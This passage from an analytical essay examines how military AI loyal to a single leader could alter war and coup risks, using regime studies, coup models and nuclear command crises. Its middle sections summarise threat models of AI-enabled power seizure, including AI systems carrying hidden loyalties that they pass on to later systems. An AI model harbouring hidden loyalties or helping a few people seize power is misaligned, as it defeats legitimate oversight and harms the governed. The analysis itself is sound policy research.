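Classifying the regimes is also difficult. Weeks treats Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, as a strongman in 1967, when Egypt went to war with Israel. Alexander Downes, another of the reviewers, points to research that describes Nasser as locked in a struggle with his own military chief, Abdel Hakim Amer. Amer sent troops into the Sinai without consulting Nasser, and the intelligence agencies, which Amer controlled, were so busy spying on Nasser and his allies that they learned little about Israel's army. If this account is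 right, Weeks's classification attributes to Nasser a war that his rival did much to start, and an analyst who took Nasser for the army's effective principal that spring should have been watching Amer instead. Weeks agreed that the case is hard to classify and left it to specialists on Egypt.

By Weisiger's count, the four types also leave out nearly three-fifths of all years of authoritarian rule. They cover 2,053 years but omit 1,475 under new and unstable regimes and 1,446 under other stable ones, such as the Gulf monarchies and Iran after 1979. Weeks replied that she lacked comparable data on many of these states and that newer datasets should allow others to check her findings.

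A classification can also go out of date. Reiter, who introduced the roundtable, noted that Weeks generally classes China after 1976 as a machine, and inferred that it was unlikely to start dangerous disputes over Taiwan or the South China Sea. Two years later, China abolished the two-term limit on its presidency. Before applying the machines' record to China today, an analyst must decide whether the party elite could still remove Xi Jinping.

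China is not a typical case. The states most likely to build the best military AI are large and powerful, and there have been few such states under each kind of rule. Weeks's models allow for military power, which partly answers this objection. Weisiger also noticed that more than 60 per cent of the machine years came from communist states. He wondered whether communism explained their caution, since a government that believes history is on its side has less reason to hurry. His preliminary check suggested otherwise, because the peaceful record came mainly from non-communist machines, such as Mexico under its long-ruling party, Malaysia under Mahathir Mohamad, and Kenya and Tanzania after independence. This helps Weeks's theory by making communist ideology a less likely explanation, but it is less reassuring for Taiwan, because none of these countries had anything like China's power or its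 territorial claims.

Most of the disputes in such data are minor. A warship firing a warning shot at a trawler can count as one dispute, and so can the invasion of Kuwait. A regime with a high rate of disputes may therefore be more of a nuisance than a mortal danger. The results on wars help a little, but they rest on few cases. Juntas lost three of their eight wars in the data, and Imperial Japan fought four of the eight. Weisiger shows that other reasonable ways of counting Japan's wars would make the juntas' record about as bad as the personalist regimes'. Hein Goemans, the third reviewer, adds that a state can start a dispute alone but not a war, so war also depends on the target's choices.

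Goemans also doubts that an audience always restrains a leader. He argues that General Leopoldo Galtieri, the head of Argentina's junta, invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 because he feared that the navy's commander, Admiral Jorge Anaya, would otherwise overthrow him. Weeks replied that her theory already includes this pressure, and that the officers had wanted the islands before they took power. On either account, the men who could remove Galtieri pushed him towards war. A party elite could do the same if it was nationalist enough, so an analyst needs to know what the elite wants as well as whether it can remove the leader. The evidence on juntas is the weakest part of the study, and *Are Military Regimes Really Belligerent?* (Kim, 2016) questions whether military rule itself makes states aggressive.

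The results may also depend on how researchers set up the statistics. Weeks's data have a row for each pair of states in each year, so a single dictator who rules for 20 years alongside 150 other states fills 3,000 rows. Goemans objected that so many rows can make a finding look more certain than it is. Weeks answered that distance, trade and shared interests are among the best predictors of conflict and make sense only for pairs of states.

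*Checks and Balances* instead compares individual leaders year by year, using a measure of how willing each was to use force. It finds that greater willingness led to clearly more disputes under machines and bosses, but made little difference under democracies, juntas and strongmen. On this evidence, party elites are poor at restraining an aggressive leader, the opposite of what Weeks would expect.

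This does not overturn her study, because the chapter's model leaves out factors such as distance and alliances, and according to the chapter, including them might change the result. Strongmen and junta heads also tend to be highly willing to use force, so there may be too few reluctant ones to compare them with. But the result is a good reason to study the individual leader even when a party seems to be in charge.

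### Turning the pattern into a number

Suppose that analysts on an island are trying to estimate the chance that the country across the strait will attack in the next ten years. They have ruled out constitutional control of its AI, but they are not sure whether the AI answers to the leader, the party or the military. They can combine what they believe about the principal with what they believe about each principal's behaviour:

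P(attack) = Σ P(principal) × P(attack given principal)

The symbol Σ means that the analysts work out the product for each possible principal and add the results. The possibilities must not overlap, and the beliefs about them must sum to 1. All the numbers in this example are invented. The analysts put the chance that the AI answers to the leader at 0.6, to the party at 0.3 and to the military at 0.1. They put the chance of an attack within ten years at 0.10 under the leader, 0.05 under the party and 0.08 under the military. The table shows this estimate and two ways new evidence might change it.

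| Case | Leader | Party | Military | Chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.060 | 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015 | 0.1 × 0.08 = 0.008 | 0.083 |
| Stronger evidence that the leader is in control | 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.080 | 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.0075 | 0.05 × 0.08 = 0.004 | 0.0915 |
| Leader twice as likely to attack | 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.120 | 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015 | 0.1 × 0.08 = 0.008 | 0.143 |

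The estimated chance of attack rises by less than one percentage point if the analysts become much surer that the leader controls the AI, but by six points if they learn that he is twice as likely to attack as they had assumed. Greater certainty about who is in control changes little because the chances of attack they first assigned to the three principals did not differ much. Even if the analysts knew exactly whom the AI obeyed, their estimate could only move to 0.10, 0.05 or 0.08.

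The value of evidence also depends on what the island would do with it. Suppose its government will buy expensive coastal missiles if the chance of attack exceeds 0.12. Learning who the principal is would not be enough to justify the missiles, because the estimated chance would still be at most 0.10. Evidence that the leader was twice as dangerous as the analysts had thought would justify them. The analysts should therefore spend more of the next year studying his aims, health and past behaviour in crises, and less on who holds the credentials.

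Different numbers would reverse the advice. If the chance of attack were 0.25 under the leader and 0.01 under the party, with everything else as in the first estimate, the overall chance would be 0.161. Learning that the party was in control would lower the estimate to 0.01, and the island could save its money. So identifying the principal is most useful when the possible principals would behave very differently. Before starting a long investigation into who controls a rival's AI, an analyst should check whether any answer could change what her government does.

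The historical studies can help the analyst estimate the chances of attack, but she can't simply copy their rates. The nuclear study's figure of 0.00015 a year, which covers disputes of any size, comes to about 0.0015 over ten years, or one chance in 670. It is so low partly because most pairs of countries, like Bolivia and Nepal, have nothing to fight about. A better starting point is the record of the two states concerned. If the rival has attacked the island once in the past hundred years, a ten-year chance of about 0.10 is a reasonable first guess. The analyst could then raise it if the rival has since come under one unchecked leader, or lower it if a cautious party elite has gained the power to remove the leader.

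She still shouldn't treat the result as a forecast for any particular year. As Goemans points out, a regime's type usually stays the same for long periods, so it can't explain why the same regime went to war in 1938 but not in 1933. If the rival starts moving landing craft to the coast, that should count for far more than the historical averages.

### Why obedient machines could change the rates

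The historical rates describe regimes, but the formula depends on whom the AI answers to. The two can differ, because a party that can still remove its leader may have let him take control of the military's AI. There is no historical rate for that arrangement. The analyst might start between the rates for party rule and personal rule, and move closer to the rate for personal rule as the armed forces come to depend on the AI.

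Obedient machines could also weaken the restraint that Weeks credits to party elites. Those elites restrain a leader because he fears they will remove him, which usually takes help from people with guns. If armed machines obey only the leader, the politburo can still vote against a war but may be unable to enforce the vote. The regime could then behave much more like a boss's, even with the same constitution and the same senior party members.

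Even an elite that kept its power might use it less. Elites are cautious partly because war kills their own soldiers, and a war fought mainly by machines would kill fewer of them. Voters and legislatures are cautious partly for the same reason, so the rate for constitutional states could rise too. An enemy could still bomb cities and wreck the economy. But a government might come to think it would lose little by making small attacks, and some small attacks lead to large wars.

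Other changes would make some wars less likely. Past rates of war include wars that armies began without permission. In 1931, for example, Japan's army in Manchuria started a war there against the prime minister's direct orders. Machines that obeyed only the civilian government would not have done so, though the war would probably still have started if they had answered to the officers in Manchuria.

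The historical rate of disputes under personal rulers may carry over to states with obedient AI better than the other rates do. Weeks attributes these rulers' disputes partly to the absence of anyone who can stop them and partly to the kind of man who wins personal power, and an obedient AI changes neither, at least at first. But human armies have sometimes been slow, incompetent or unwilling to carry out a dictator's orders, which prevented some attacks and lowered the historical rate. A reliable AI could remove that obstacle, so an analyst who uses the old rate for a personal ruler may well underestimate future disputes.

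## Whether an AI loyal to one leader makes a coup more or less likely

A coup is an illegal seizure of state power by people inside the state. The soldiers who fight a ruler's wars can also remove him, so an AI that obeyed only the ruler would probably make coups by officers rarer. It would also make it easier for him to stage a self-coup, an illegal extension of power by a leader already in office, and it would give the people who build and run the AI a new route to power. Whether the total risk rises or falls depends on the kind of state and on how many soldiers the machines have replaced.

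A coup is unlikely in any one year, but the risk adds up over decades. The online text *coups and regimes* counts 491 attempts since 1950, or about 4 per cent a year for an average country, and about half of them succeeded. *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (Paine 2022) reports that insider coups have ended 35 per cent of authoritarian regimes since 1945.

### The guardianship dilemma

A ruler needs forces strong enough to defeat foreign enemies and rebels, but forces that strong can also overthrow him. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. Rulers usually respond with coup-proofing, meaning measures to stop their forces from overthrowing them, which often make the forces less competent. A ruler may promote officers from his own ethnic group, as Saddam Hussein did with Iraq's Sunni Arabs, set up a second armed force to watch the first, or keep the army short of money.

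In the older theories, a ruler coup-proofs his army unless he expects a strong challenge from outside the regime, when he puts competence first. Paine revises this by noting that an army can be disloyal either by staging a coup or by staying in barracks while a crowd storms the palace. A competent army can expect the next government to keep it on, so it has less reason to save the current one. A dictator who faces a mass uprising may therefore still prefer a loyal army to a competent one, unless the rebels would destroy the army too.

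McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, go further and argue that the dilemma, as people usually state it, is wrong. In their model, a ruler picks a general and gives him an army, and the general then decides whether to rebel. Whoever is in power afterwards has to face an outside enemy. The general compares two expected payoffs:

staying loyal = w × b

attempting a coup = s × w − c

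The chance that the general's army defeats the enemy is w, the chance that his coup succeeds is s, and what he loses by attempting it is c. His reward under the present ruler is b, on a scale from 0 (dead or in prison) to 1 (ruling the country himself). w and s each equal the army's strength divided by the combined strength of the army and its opponent, and the army's strength is the general's competence multiplied by his resources.

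Suppose the army has strength 4 and the ruler's own guards have strength 1, so a coup has a 4/5, or 0.8, chance of success. Let b be 0.5 and c be 0.1. If the enemy has strength 12, the army has a 4/16, or 0.25, chance of beating it. Loyalty is then worth 0.125 to the general and a coup 0.1, so he stays loyal. If the enemy has strength 1, the army's chance of beating it rises to 0.8. Loyalty is then worth 0.4 and a coup 0.54, so he rebels. A strong enemy keeps the army loyal because the general gains less from seizing a state that will probably lose a war.

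A ruler who knows how strong the enemy is can adjust the army's pay and resources to keep it loyal. He gets into trouble when his general knows more about the enemy than he does. If he builds an army to face an enemy of strength 12 and the general learns that its real strength is 1, the ruler has paid for the army that overthrows him. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that the smaller this gap in knowledge, the weaker the dilemma. An AI could therefore help a ruler stay in power even if it commanded no robots. If it read the raw intelligence and reported honestly to him, his generals would find it harder to exaggerate a threat or hide that one had faded.

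### What coup-proofing costs in battle

Iraq's war with Iran from 1980 to 1988 gives some idea of how much guarding against coups can weaken an army, because Saddam Hussein ran his army in two different ways. In the war's later years, Iraqi forces fought much better than theories about coup-proofed dictatorships would predict. *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance* (Talmadge 2013) attributes the improvement to Saddam's changing view of the threats he faced, which led him to change how the army promoted and trained officers, organized command and handled information. After the war his policies changed again, and his army performed badly in 1991 and 2003.

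Each of these practices can protect a ruler and weaken an army. Officers who owe their rank to loyalty may be poor tacticians. Large exercises teach units to work together, which is also what a coup requires. Making commanders ask the capital for permission makes it harder for them to join a plot, but it also slows their response to a breakthrough. Officers who are afraid to talk to one another won't conspire or pass on warnings.

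The comparison is more persuasive than one between two different states because the country and the ruler stayed the same. But the American-led coalition that beat Iraq in 1991 was far stronger than Iran had been in 1988, and even a well-run Iraqi army would probably have lost to it. Talmadge's book *The Dictator's Army* adds evidence from Iran and from North and South Vietnam, and shows that such practices can differ even between units of one army.

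McMahon and Slantchev doubt that rulers choose incompetent officers on purpose. Competence and money both make an army stronger, but only money costs the ruler anything, so a ruler wary of his army does better to hire a good general and give him less to spend. They support this with the careers of Saddam's senior officers after the war with Iran. Their argument weakens the claim that dictators prefer incompetent officers, but an underfunded army is also weaker. On either account, neighbours of a dictator who fears a coup have often faced a weaker force than his country could have afforded.

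### What obedient machines would change

A ruler's security forces limit him because they can overthrow him, let others do it, or refuse particular orders, according to *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could slowly lose influence as AI takes over their work. Machines that obeyed him would do none of these things, so they would remove both dangers in Paine's account. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a dictator who builds a police force and army of drones and robots, and no longer has to worry that his soldiers and police will abandon him.

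The political scientist Heather Roff noted in a 2016 post on the blog Duck of Minerva that a ruler must normally reward the people who carry out his repression, who want pay, status and a say in policy. A ruler who can automate the repression owes them much less, and can frighten former supporters he once had to reward.

The change in military competence may matter more to other states. A more capable general is a more dangerous plotter, but a ruler can improve a targeting system that obeys only him without making it more likely to turn on him. He could therefore let his machines train together on a large scale, share information freely and act without waiting for the capital. He could also send his best units to the border instead of keeping them near the palace. If the machines worked as he hoped, the same changes that made him safer at home would make his forces more dangerous to everyone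 else.

A leader who is safer from coups might be calmer, since he would have less need of a foreign crisis to rally support. But unchecked leaders started more disputes than party leaders in Weeks's study, which offers little support for this idea.

The risk of a coup could also rise before it falls. McMahon and Slantchev describe a theory by Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni that soldiers overthrow new democracies because they expect the new government to cut the army once it no longer needs them for repression. Officers who learn that robots will replace them in five years have a similar reason to act now, while they still command troops. A ruler might therefore automate quietly, starting with the units nearest to him, or promise his officers comfortable jobs, though he will later have no reason to keep paying for them.

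### Forethought's argument

Forethought gives the fullest account of how AI could help someone seize power, in democracies as well as dictatorships. It considers AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as strategy, weapons design and persuasion, and identifies three sources of danger.

One possibility is a workforce of machines that are openly loyal to the head of an institution. A government could end up with one without planning a coup, as in Forethought's scenario of hurriedly bought robot soldiers. A head of state who is the legal commander of the armed forces has a respectable reason to insist that military AI obey him. Human soldiers can also be unsure whether the law or the leader comes first, but many refuse orders that seem clearly wrong.

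Hidden loyalties are another danger. AI systems that have them could pass them on to later systems they help build. The head of an AI project could arrange this most easily after replacing most of the human staff who might notice.

The last danger is that a few people with exclusive access to far better AI could out-plan their opponents, even if the army were still entirely human. Forethought expects access to narrow as models become more expensive and more dangerous to release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of the systems that AI companies use internally before or instead of selling them, argues that governments know little about what these systems can do, so a small group could prepare a coup quickly and in secret.

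These dangers reinforce one another. A company chief with openly loyal machines could use them to create hidden loyalties, and a president with the best AI adviser could ask it how to get loyal machines into the army. Forethought names heads of state, military officers and leaders of AI projects as the people most likely to plot a coup, because each group already has part of what one requires. Heads of state can demand obedience on legal grounds, officers command the armed systems, and developers decide how the AI behaves.

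A coup would not require a fully automated army. Forethought cites the 1967 overthrow of Dahomey's president by 60 troops and a 1981 coup in Ghana by only ten soldiers. Such small groups win because no one else intervenes. So a leader with a few hundred loyal machines in the capital might be able to do a great deal while most of his army was still human.

Forethought supports its argument mainly with invented scenarios and analogies to past coups, which is unavoidable for something that has not happened. It gives good reasons to think that certain coups would become easier, but it makes no claim about how many powerful people would want to seize power if they could, and so does not estimate how often anyone would try.

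### How many people have to agree

The argument that machines make a coup easier is largely that they leave fewer people who could refuse to take part. Suppose that a president needs ten commanders to comply in order to close the legislature, and each independently refuses with probability 0.2. The chance that all ten comply is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. If machines do the work of eight commanders, only two people have to comply, and the chance rises almost sixfold to 0.8², or 0.64, although those two are no more willing than before.

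Commanders rarely decide independently whether to back a coup. The political scientist Naunihal Singh studied coup attempts around the world from 1950 to 2000 and interviewed people involved in several in Ghana. He argues that a coup is a coordination game, in which each officer wants to do whatever he thinks the others will do. Good Authority's *anyone planning a coup should read this first* says plotters often seize the main radio station so that they can announce that nearly the whole army supports them. According to a review of Singh's book in Australian Outlook, higher-ranking plotters tend to succeed more often, and successful plotters bluff senior officers into thinking that the majority has already changed sides.

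A simple way to allow for this is to assume that the mood in the army is equally likely to be favourable or hostile to the president. Each commander refuses with probability 0.02 if the mood is favourable and 0.38 if it is hostile, so the average is still 0.2. In the extreme case, all the commanders do the same thing.

| How the commanders decide | Chance that all ten comply | Chance that both of two comply |
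|---|---|---|
| Independently | 11% | 64% |
| Partly according to a shared mood | 41% | 67% |
| All do the same thing | 80% | 80% |

The more closely the commanders follow one another, the less the president gains by replacing them with machines, and he gains nothing if they all do the same thing. The calculation that assumes they decide independently therefore overstates this gain, perhaps by a lot.

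It may also exaggerate by assuming that a single refusal stops the coup. If the president needs only eight of the ten, and they decide independently, his chance is about 68 per cent. But a commander who refuses early may warn the legislature, which makes one refusal more damaging than the loss of one unit. A state that automates its army would have to choose the last two people with great care, because keeping the president's chance at 11 per cent would require each of them to refuse with probability 0.67 instead of 0.2.

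Ten thousand drones running copies of one model have almost no independence from one another. They will tend to obey or refuse together, so they count roughly as one commander. If the developers have trained the model well to refuse illegal orders, all the drones may stay on the ground, which would be a stronger check than a divided officer corps. If they have trained it badly, nobody is left to make up for the mistake. Buying AI from several suppliers would restore some independence if their models differed enough.

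South Korea shows how refusal can work. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly and the National Election Commission. A Seoul court later found that he had told the head of the Army's special forces to break down the Assembly's doors and drag out the people inside, meaning the lawmakers. He had also told another commander to carry on even if the lawmakers voted to lift martial law, since he could declare it again, as The Dong-Ilbo's *Court rejects Yoon’s martial law claim* (2026) reports. The lawmakers voted to lift it, and the troops withdrew. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it partly credited citizens who resisted and soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

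In September 2026, a court sentenced five former commanders to between nine and 18 years in prison for their part, including sending the troops, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026). All five had complied to that extent. If each had an independent 0.2 chance of refusing, all five would comply about a third of the time, so the outcome is weak evidence about whether the arithmetic is right. The case is more useful for showing that a person can obey an easy order and then stall on a worse one. Commanders who had sent troops to the building did not get the lawmakers out of it, whereas machines loyal to Yoon would have gone through the doors as soon as he ordered it. A calculation with one yes-or-no decision per commander leaves out this partial obedience.

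The sentences may make future South Korean officers more willing to refuse unlawful orders. Yoon himself was sentenced to life in prison for leading an insurrection, a judgment he has appealed, and to seven years in a separate case. In the second case, the appeals court held that officials need not follow unlawful instructions, according to The Korea Herald's *Yoon Suk Yeol's sentence rises to 7 years in prison on appeal*. Such rulings influence people who fear prison, but they would influence an AI only if its developers had trained it to follow them.

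### Three different risks

An AI loyal to the leader changes the risk of an officers' coup, a self-coup, and a seizure of power by whoever runs the AI. The table gives a rough judgement of these risks for each kind of state, assuming its armed forces depend heavily on machines that obey the leader.

| Kind of state | Coup by officers | Self-coup | Seizure by whoever runs the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
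| Personalist regime | Much less likely | Little change, because the leader already has most of the power | More likely |
| Party regime | Less likely | More likely, at the expense of the party elite | More likely |
| Junta | Less likely | More likely, at the expense of the other officers | More likely |
| Constitutional state | Rare already | More likely, at the expense of courts and the legislature | More likely |

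So a personal dictator would gain the most protection from loyal machines, while a party or legislature that let its leader have them would take on most of the new danger. Self-coups have been less common than ordinary coups, perhaps partly because a leader in office still needs soldiers to act for him, an obstacle that loyal machines would remove. Wikipedia's *Coup d'état*, a weaker source than the others, gives about 148 self-coup attempts between 1946 and early 2021.

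The overall risk of a coup can stay the same while its sources change. Suppose, with invented figures, that in a party regime the yearly chance of an officers' coup falls from 3 per cent to 1, the chance of a self-coup rises from 1 per cent to 2, and the chance of a seizure by the AI's controllers rises from almost nothing to 1. The total is still about 4 per cent, but most of it now comes from the leader and the AI's controllers, whom the country's coup-proofing was never meant to stop.

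Success rates are also a poor guide to whether coups have become easier. *When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which plotters act as soon as their chances justify the risk of execution, which is why about half of all attempts succeed whatever the regime. If the model is right, AI that made coups easier would lead to more attempts, but the share that succeeded might hardly change.

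### Objections

Machines still need people to repair them, load them and update their software, and these people can refuse to work. They would be a real check on a long war or an occupation, but a weaker one on a self-coup, which may be over in a night, before the drones need servicing. A reader who replied to Roff's essay pointed out that the remote operators of riot-control robots could be fewer than the police they replaced and work in a handful of buildings. A few armed loyalists could guard the operators, and digital records would show who had disobeyed.

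Another objection is that AI is too unreliable for a sensible ruler to trust it with his life. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because AI agents can break the law and act against the regime, and no government will manage to align them with its values. If so, a dictator would be badly mistaken to dismiss his human guards. This is a good reason to expect cautious rulers to keep some human guards for years, but it is less convincing as a permanent limit because it assumes that engineers will never solve a problem many of them are working on.

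Unreliable AI can still do political damage. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems used under different kinds of government and finds that the features that help authoritarian rule are not necessarily tied to accurate or advanced AI. A surveillance system that often accuses the wrong people may still frighten everyone. A self-coup leaves less room for failure, because a leader whose machines stop at the Assembly's gates may not get another chance. But he may not know that they will stop, and overconfidence in a bad system could lead him to attempt a coup he would not have attempted if he were better informed.

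The strongest objection to the claim that a loyal AI would make a ruler safer is that its developers would become his new guards. He can't train or inspect a large AI model himself, so he depends on engineers who could change whom it obeys. They would be in the general's position in McMahon and Slantchev's model, probably with a wider gap between their knowledge and the ruler's. A ruler can count tanks and may understand something of war, but he is unlikely to know what an AI will do after its next update.

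He could respond as rulers always have, by choosing engineers for their loyalty, dividing them into rival teams and restricting what they may tell each other, but these measures would probably make the AI worse. An obedient AI would give him loyalty without a loss of competence only if he already had engineers who were both able and trustworthy. Otherwise, coup-proofing would still sacrifice some competence, as it does in an army. Still, a ruler might reasonably prefer this problem to that of controlling an army, because a few hundred engineers are easier to watch and have no tanks.

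### What each coup would mean for a neighbour

An officers' coup may replace the leader but keep the same ruling group, or it may bring in new rulers with new aims. A neighbour needs to know which has happened and who now has the credentials for the AI. If the coup fails, the neighbour has reason to worry even though the same man is in office. Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin argue in *The Rush To Personalize* that dictators tend to concentrate power rapidly after surviving a coup attempt. A party regime may turn into a personalist one within months, and its leader will have a new reason to replace his officers with machines.

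A self-coup is easier for foreigners to underrate because the president, the flag and the foreign ministry stay the same, and the law that names the AI's declared principal may too. But the people who could have stopped a war can no longer do so. The island's analysts put the ten-year chance of attack at 0.05 under the party and 0.10 under the leader, so a successful self-coup against the party would double their estimate even if no ships had moved. It would help them to watch for less obvious signs beforehand, such as a new unit of machines near the capital that reports only to the leader.

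If the people who run the AI seized power, a neighbour might not find out for some time. The president could go on giving speeches while the head of the computing centre decided what the drones did. Threats or offers made to the president would reach someone who could not act on them. Historical rates of dispute initiation would not apply, because no state has been ruled by the people who run its AI. An assessing state can prepare by studying the senior people in a rival's AI projects as carefully as it studies the generals, including their politics and their quarrels with the government.

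The neighbour could also be suspected of a coup attempt. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists a country's foreign enemies among those who might take over its military AI. A leader whose military AI suddenly disobeyed him would have to decide quickly whether his engineers, his officers or a foreign intelligence service was responsible. If he wrongly blamed the neighbour, he could attack it over a domestic plot.

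## Who controls the AI when a leader dies or is overthrown

Every leader eventually dies or leaves office, even in states that never have a coup. A low risk of coups therefore doesn't settle what happens to a state's AI when its leader goes. A ruler who relies on machines that obey only him could make coups almost impossible but leave his country with no agreed commander if he has a stroke.

The closest evidence comes from nuclear weapons, which a few people also control with codes and special devices. *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (Sokolski and Tertrais, 2013) collects cases in which political upheaval threatened that control. By their count, four of the nine states that have built nuclear weapons (France, China, Pakistan and the Soviet Union or Russia) have had such a crisis. A leader's injury or illness can also disrupt control. After a gunman shot Ronald Reagan in 1981, the codes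 that proved his identity as president ended up in an FBI evidence bag. When Boris Yeltsin had a heart attack in 1995, his chief of security illegally took his nuclear command device.

### What the AI might do

Suppose Norvia's leader dies and three people claim to be in charge: his deputy, the minister of defence and the chief of the Bureau of Correspondence. How Norvia's military AI responds depends on how its engineers trained it and who holds its credentials.

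If Norvia's leader died, its AI might stop operating. The drones would land and the planning software would refuse all orders. A neighbour might be relieved, but its generals would also know that Norvia's defences were down, perhaps for only a few days. Building an AI to stop when the leader dies also gives his enemies, at home and abroad, another reason to kill him.

The AI might obey the deputy, if the leader had registered him as successor. This outcome would least alarm a neighbour that already knew the deputy. But a leader may prefer to name nobody, because a known successor gains from the leader's death. The registration may also be out of date. When Lyndon Johnson took over from John F. Kennedy in 1963, the head of the White House Military Office found that nobody had updated the president's identification codes for six months.

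The AI might obey whoever holds the credentials, probably the bureau's chief. Foreign governments could then spend weeks negotiating with a deputy who had no control over it. Something similar happened with Pakistan's nuclear secrets after its ruler, General Zia ul-Haq, died suddenly in 1988. The new president, Ghulam Ishaq Khan, kept the programme's secret files instead of giving them to the prime minister. When he had to retire in 1993, he handed them to the army.

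Copies of the AI might follow different claimants. The northern command's copy might obey the minister, for example, while the capital's copy obeys the bureau. A neighbour could agree a ceasefire with one claimant and still come under attack from the other's drones. It might not be able to tell whose drones they were.

Finally, the AI might keep carrying out the dead leader's orders. If he had told it to blockade an island until the islanders surrendered, the blockade would continue. Threats and concessions would be useless unless someone had the power to change the order.

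If a leader died and the AI kept running, a neighbouring state might notice nothing for a day or two. Governments sometimes hide a leader's death, and North Korea announced Kim Jong Il's two days late. Routine drone patrols run by the AI would make a death easier to hide. A response to something new, such as an offer the neighbour made that morning, would be better evidence that someone was in command.

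### Algeria, April 1961

In April 1961, France was preparing to hold its fourth nuclear test around 1 May at Reggan, a base in the Algerian Sahara. On the night of 21 April, generals who opposed Algerian independence seized Algiers. The device was at Reggan under General Jean Thiry, who took his orders from Paris.

President Charles de Gaulle's government told Thiry to carry out the test early. Maurice Challe, the leader of the revolt, knew Thiry from the air force and asked him to save the bomb for the rebels. Thiry gave him no clear answer. On 23 April, the commander of French forces in the Sahara joined the revolt and ordered every unit in the region to obey Challe. This put the officers who ran the base in a difficult position, because they answered to Paris for the tests but to the Sahara command for local defence. Some soldiers there openly sympathised with the rebels, so the base's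 commander kept the tanks in the desert on an exercise.

A heavily guarded convoy set off for the test tower with nothing in it, and an engineer drove the nuclear core there in a small Citroën. At 3:00 on the morning of 25 April, the base cut its communications with Algiers. At 6:05 it detonated the device in bad weather, producing perhaps a twentieth of the expected force. Nobody at Reggan knew that the rebel generals had given up about four hours earlier.

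Tertrais, who reconstructed these events, thinks the rebels never came close to capturing the device. De Gaulle seems to have moved the test forward mainly to show that he was still in charge. The rebels also could not easily have used the device as a weapon, because the machinery for assembling it was in the test tower. But they could have announced that they had the bomb, and that alone might have been useful to them. Reid Pauly and Scott Sagan, who assess the cases in the same volume, find the episode more worrying because the outcome depended on Thiry's choice.

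Tertrais found no evidence that the United States knew what was happening at Reggan, and the details stayed secret for several weeks. An analyst today would have satellite pictures, but they would not have shown which general's orders Thiry meant to follow.

### China, 1966 to 1971

Mao Zedong remained China's leader throughout the Cultural Revolution, the campaign he launched in 1966 against supposed enemies within the Communist Party, but it was sometimes unclear who controlled the country's nuclear programme. A unit called 22 Base, under the defence ministry's science commission, kept the warheads, and the missile force had none in peacetime.

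In September 1966, engineers at China's main nuclear weapons factory, in Qinghai province, split into rival factions. In October, the missile force fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead over populated areas to a target zone in Xinjiang, where the warhead exploded as planned. Some people regarded the test as unauthorised. The next January, Mao's nephew led radicals who tried to take over nuclear sites, and Nie Rongzhen, the head of the nuclear programme, had them intercepted. In February, the military commander of Xinjiang threatened to seize the test site unless Mao restrained the Red Guards, the young radicals carrying out much of the Cultural Revolution. In March, Premier Zhou Enlai imposed martial law in Qinghai and put the army in charge of the factory.

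By 1969, officers had begun moving the main warhead store to tunnels under the mountains of Shaanxi province, farther from the unrest and the Soviet border. That October, the defence minister, Lin Biao, put the armed forces on higher alert, apparently without Mao's approval. Mao was furious, and Lin died in a plane crash in 1971 after losing the power struggle that followed.

Even an AI that was perfectly loyal to Mao would have had to work out who was speaking for him. The radicals, his nephew, his defence minister and Zhou could all have claimed to speak for him. A leader who wants his AI to obey only him therefore needs a reliable way to prove that an order is his. De Gaulle relied on his commanders to recognise his voice, but software can now imitate a voice.

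Foreign governments had to guess at much of this. In September 1969, the US secretary of state sent President Nixon a memorandum on a possible Soviet attack on China's nuclear sites. An American intelligence report of October 1971 still placed a central warhead store near the old factory in Qinghai. According to Mark Stokes, who wrote the volume's chapter on China, the move to Shaanxi had begun two years earlier. A state that relied on that report to try to capture or destroy the warheads might have attacked the wrong site.

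### Moscow, August 1991

On 18 August 1991, a group of senior Soviet officials tried to take power from President Mikhail Gorbachev, who was on holiday in Crimea. They included Dmitry Yazov, the defence minister, and Vladimir Kryuchkov, the chairman of the KGB, the Soviet security service. Gorbachev, Yazov and the chief of the general staff each had one of the three Chegets, portable command devices that connected the country's leaders to its nuclear forces.

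Gorbachev's device had priority. The other two normally let their holders confer with him, but gave them further powers if his device was out of contact for long enough. The table follows the reconstruction by Nikolai Sokov, who wrote the volume's chapter on Soviet weapons.

| Time | Gorbachev's device | The other two devices |
|---|---|---|
| Before the coup | With him in Crimea | For conferring with him |
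| 18 August, 4:32 pm | Still in Crimea, but cut off | Begin to gain his powers |
| 19 August, morning | Still cut off | Yazov or the chief of staff raises the alert level, which falls again by the afternoon |
| 19 August, evening | In Moscow at the defence ministry, reportedly wiped | Still with full powers |
| 21 August | Gorbachev regains control after about 73 hours | Presumably back to their normal role |

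An air force navigator told Sokov that during the higher alert, crews at his base near Khabarovsk loaded nuclear weapons onto aircraft for the first time he could remember. Sokov thinks the plotters may have been warning the West not to interfere and that they could easily have mistaken a foreign military move for a provocation.

Specialists still disagree about whether the plotters could have launched the missiles. Sokov believes they could have ordered retaliation if the warning system had reported an attack, but isn't sure they could have fired first. Pauly and Sagan think it plausible that they could have. Tertrais writes that the heads of the three strategic services decided to cut the plotters off from the command system. The commander of the missile forces also visibly lowered the alert level of his mobile missiles, allegedly to reassure Washington. By another account, he recalled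 them to have their crews watched. A foreign government had little hope of settling in three days a question that experts still dispute more than 20 years later.

After the coup failed, the KGB lost control of the president's bodyguards and then of his communications. As far as Sokov could tell, the nuclear command system itself stayed the same.

### Lessons from the three cases

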